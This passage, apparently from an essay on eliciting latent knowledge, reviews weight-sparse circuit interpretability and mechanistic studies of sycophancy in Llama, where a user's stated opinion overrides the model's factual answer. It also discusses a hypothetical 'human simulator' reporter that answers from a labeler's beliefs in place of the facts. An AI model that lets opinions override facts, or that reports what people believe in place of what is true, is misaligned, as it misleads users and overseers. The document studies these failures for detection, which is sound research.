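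Size here means the number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining units. This differs from the number of logic gates, since each edge multiplies one number by another. At the same level of error, circuits from the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the network depended on it.

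The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 edges. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The network then produces the matching mark.

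Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using a shortcut instead of counting the open brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in a list of ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two in a list of 100 tokens give only 0.02, so by this measure the long nested list looks less nested than the short flat one.

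Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would mislead the model, and the lists did so even when the whole network was running. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. A reporter that passes every training question could fail in the same way, because "answer from the picture" is a compact rule that fits typical videos, just as averaging is a compact rule that fits typical lists.

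The researchers took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and their pruning left in some units that made almost no difference. Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have a meaning a person can state, far more than in a dense model.

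Gao and colleagues had preliminary results using "bridges" for existing dense models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. To test a bridge, they run part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and check that the output stays close to the dense model's. A bridge does part of an honest reporter's job by translating the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's more readable terms, but somebody still has to work out what those terms mean.

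All of these circuits continue code. Nobody has asked them anything, and their training data contain no labeler whose mistakes they could copy.

### Three roles for a model of the user

Evidence of a human simulator has to come from models that talk to people. A chat model might represent its user's beliefs without using them, use them to understand the question, or answer from them instead of from the facts. Only the last is the failure that the human simulator stands for. In principle, researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the model's internal state.

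The table shows the results we would expect from each reporter when the officer asks about the data center on the quiet night, when only the technician enters.

| Experiment | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Read the officer's belief off the internal state | Possible, if it models the officer | Possible |
| Change the represented meaning of "anyone" from intruders to all people | "No" becomes "yes" | Stays "no" |
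| Change the represented belief to "an intruder came" | Stays "no" | "No" becomes "yes" |

The first experiment can't distinguish between the reporters. Models also do best on it, since the tests of belief and knowledge described earlier show that capable models can often report what somebody falsely believes. The third experiment is the informative one, and sycophancy researchers have come close to running it.

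### How a stated opinion overrides an answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared a model's internal processing of a plain question with its processing of the same question with a user's opinion attached. In the later layers, the opinion first shifted the model's preference towards the user's answer, and then moved its internal representations far away from those for the plain question.

To test whether these changes cause the sycophancy, the study used activation patching, copying internal values from one run of a model into another at the layer where the preference shifts. Copying values from the plain run into the run with an opinion reduced sycophancy, by 36% in a Llama model. Copying values from the run with an opinion into the plain run raised sycophancy in Llama to 47%, although the user had stated no opinion there.

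*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) narrowed the cause of sycophancy to a few of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The study started with only cases in which the model had gone along with a misleading opinion, so the initial rate of sycophancy was 100%. Replacing the output of four "opinion heads" with their output from the plain run cut the rate to 13.5%, and replacing more heads made little further difference.

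Values patched in from the plain run may carry the correct answer with them, which weakens patching as evidence. The study also switched off opinion heads one at a time, which adds no information from the plain run. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on questions with a misleading opinion by up to 44% and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6%.

These results are evidence of replacement, since changing how the model handles an opinion changes its answer to a factual question. But they don't fit the human simulator well. The human simulator can evaluate a question only through the labeler's beliefs, so disabling its model of the labeler should leave it with no answer. Llama could still reach the correct answer once the opinion heads were disabled, so it behaved like a model that answers the question itself but lets an opinion override the answer.

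The override also needs very little modelling of a person. The user's opinion was in the prompt, and a head that copies it into the answer is much like a reporter that copies the guard's note. A human simulator would have to infer a belief that nobody had stated, such as what the vault's owner would conclude from a faked picture. A closer test would be to change a model's representation of a person's unstated belief and check whether the model's factual answers change to match.

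Removing the override doesn't show that the model is honest either. Researchers can score accuracy only on questions whose answers people know. On those questions, predicting a well-informed labeler's answer gives the same result as reporting the truth, so the "correct" route inside Llama could be doing either.

None of the networks in these studies is a minimal circuit. Llama has 8 billion parameters and was not selected for being small. Gao and colleagues' circuits are closer to minimal, but they are only the smallest that one pruning method could extract from one trained network, and a circuit built from scratch might need fewer parts. Christiano's conjecture and the counterexamples to it concern the smallest possible circuit, so the mechanisms found in these models can neither confirm nor refute them.
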